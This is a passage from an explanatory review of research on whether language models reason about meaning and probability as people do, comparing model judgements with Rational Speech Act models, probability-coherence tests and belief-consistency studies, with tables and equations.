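The researchers then put each model's own price estimates into the RSA equations. The resulting interpretations correlated with people's at more than 0.9, but with the same model's direct answers at 0.64 or less. Each model's estimates therefore contained the information needed to interpret prices as people do, but its direct answers didn't follow from those estimates in the way RSA predicts. The table shows how well several ways of using the models matched people's interpretations.

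| Source of the interpretations | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Prompt with RSA-style reasoning steps | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with reasoning about speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with reasoning about typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA equations with the model's own prior and speaker probabilities | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

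Reasoning steps modelled on RSA helped, which Tsvilodub and colleagues take as a sign that cognitive theory can guide language models. But a prompt that demonstrated only reasoning about normal prices helped more than the full RSA prompt, and one that covered only the speaker's goals helped less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding the model that a toaster usually costs about $50. The comparison isn't perfect, because the full RSA prompt's worked example asked whether the buyer found the toaster expensive, while the examples in the two shorter prompts asked about its price.

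The high scores for the RSA equations should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers fitted two parameters to the human data for each model and none for the direct answers. One parameter was for the cost of saying an exact number, and the other adjusted for people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. All three language models date from 2024, so newer ones may take fewer exaggerations literally.

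### What a question reveals about the person asking

When Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", he seems to take for granted that Julian does. If he asks whether John *thinks* so, the impression is weaker. Linguists call these projection inferences. Background knowledge affects them too, so people are more confident that Paul believes Julian dances salsa if they know that Julian is Cuban than if they know that he is German.

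Pan and Bergen, in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, compared GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with an RSA model on this inference because it directly concerns someone else's beliefs. The GPT models rated Paul's certainty from 0 to 1 on the same questions people had answered in an earlier experiment. The direct comparison with RSA covered "know" and "think". The table gives the AIC, a measure of how badly a prediction fits the human ratings (lower is better).

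| Predictor | AIC |
|---|---|
| RSA | 222 |
| GPT-4 | 309 |
| GPT-4o | 342 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380 |

Adding RSA's predictions to those of any GPT model significantly improved the fit to people's ratings, but adding a GPT model's predictions to RSA's did not. RSA therefore captured differences among the ratings that the GPT models missed.

The results for each verb are less one-sided. For "know", GPT-4's average rating was practically the same as people's, and RSA's was 0.14 too high. For "think", the GPT models' ratings were 0.16 to 0.25 too low and RSA's were 0.22 too high. RSA still had the better AIC because predictions do well on the statistical test if they rise and fall with people's ratings, even if they are too high throughout. RSA also had an advantage because earlier work had set its parameters using human ratings of the same two verbs.

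Pan and Bergen suggest that a model may need explicit representations of belief to make these inferences as people do. This goes beyond their evidence. They had three older models rate sentences in response to one kind of prompt, and those results can't show what language models in general lack. A network might also represent beliefs without anyone building that in.

The RSA model's listener was also not the standard one. It added two terms:

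$$L_1(b \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid b)\, P(q_{\text{main}} \mid u) + P(b)\, P(q_{\text{embedded}} \mid u)$$

Here $b$ is how strongly the speaker believes the embedded claim, such as that Julian dances salsa. The two weights are the probabilities that the question is about the main clause (what John knows) or the embedded clause (whether Julian dances). In the first case the listener reasons about the speaker, and in the second the listener relies on prior beliefs. The model's success therefore supports a mixture of reasoning about the speaker and prior beliefs, but doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes.

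### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

A system's probabilities should be consistent with one another, and the match between speaker and listener is one case of this. If the probabilities are inconsistent, it is unclear what a researcher has measured by asking for one of them.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with sums that must equal zero under the rules of probability. For two events $A$ and $B$, examples are

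$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather on a random day in England, with a separate question for each probability. People's answers usually give a value near zero for $Z_1$, which has equal numbers of positive and negative terms, but a positive value for $Z_3$, which has one more positive term than negative. The error is about twice as large when there are two extra positive terms. The language models showed the same pattern, and larger models made smaller errors.

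One explanation of the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler model. It assumes that people have a consistent underlying probability $\theta$, draw a small number $N$ of mental samples from it, and combine these with a prior centred on one half. Their average judgement is then

$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the prior. With $N = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become average judgements of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50. Put into $Z_3$, the underlying values give 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0, but the judgements give 0.08. Each judgement has an extra 1/12 added to it, and these extras cancel only when there are as many negative terms as positive ones.

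Zhu and Griffiths argue that predicting the next word amounts to a similar kind of Bayesian inference. They also found that both people's and models' repeated answers vary most around 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. But a rival theory, in which people read their mental samples with some random error, explains the models' answers equally well. Zhu and Griffiths also point out that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern in the sums, so this shared error is weak evidence that people and models share a process.

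Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reached a more favourable result by asking instead whether a single number can predict how a model will answer many questions about the same event. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average outcome.

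For each case, a model stated a probability, gave two graded judgements and made 13 yes-or-no decisions. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, screening a patient if the probability of disease is at least one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. It is also equivalent to screening when a missed case counts as twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

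Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief $z$, and that the probability of a "yes" to question $j$ rises with it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = a_j + b_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b_j > 0$$

They estimated a hidden number, $z$, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is somewhat reassuring for researchers who have to rely on ratings.

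Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

However, a given model's belief varied between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and then continue each one several times. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. A single run can therefore be misleading about the model, as in the earlier example of reasoning traces about the blue square.

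### Stable and human-like numbers

These two studies are compatible. Zhu and Griffiths tested models from 2023 on whether their probabilities for different events add up. Smolin and Wilder tested mostly newer models on whether they answer different questions about one event consistently. A system could give consistent answers about each event even if its probabilities for different events don't add up. In the Bayesian Sampler, for example, each event has a consistent underlying probability, and the errors appear only when the system reports it.

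Consistency also doesn't show whether a model's judgements resemble people's. Suppose 75% of people infer "not all" from "some". A model that gives the inference a probability of 0.95 under every wording is consistent but doesn't match the human rate. Another model might give 0.5 with one wording and 1 with another. Its average of 0.75 matches the human rate, but the model has no stable judgement, and a third wording could give almost any number. Smolin and Wilder had no human participants, and they warn that models' beliefs may work differently from people's.

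Of their three areas, Werewolf is the closest to pragmatics, because the model has to judge hidden roles from what players say, and some players are lying. But all 16 questions are about what a listener would infer, such as whether Jamie is a werewolf, and none are about what Jamie would say if she were one. Zheng and colleagues' test needs both kinds of question, since it compares the probability of an utterance given a state with the probability of the state given the utterance. A model could therefore give a steady probability that Jamie is a werewolf that doesn't follow from the probabilities it gives to what werewolves would say.

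Researchers could easily combine the two methods on ordinary implicatures. They could ask a model in many ways whether all athletes smoke after someone says that some do, and what a speaker would say in each case, then put the same questions to people. It would be reasonable to think that the model reasons as the RSA listener does if its answers were stable, its judgements as a listener followed from its judgements as a speaker, and both were close to people's. Even then, it would be possible that neither people nor the model reason that way.
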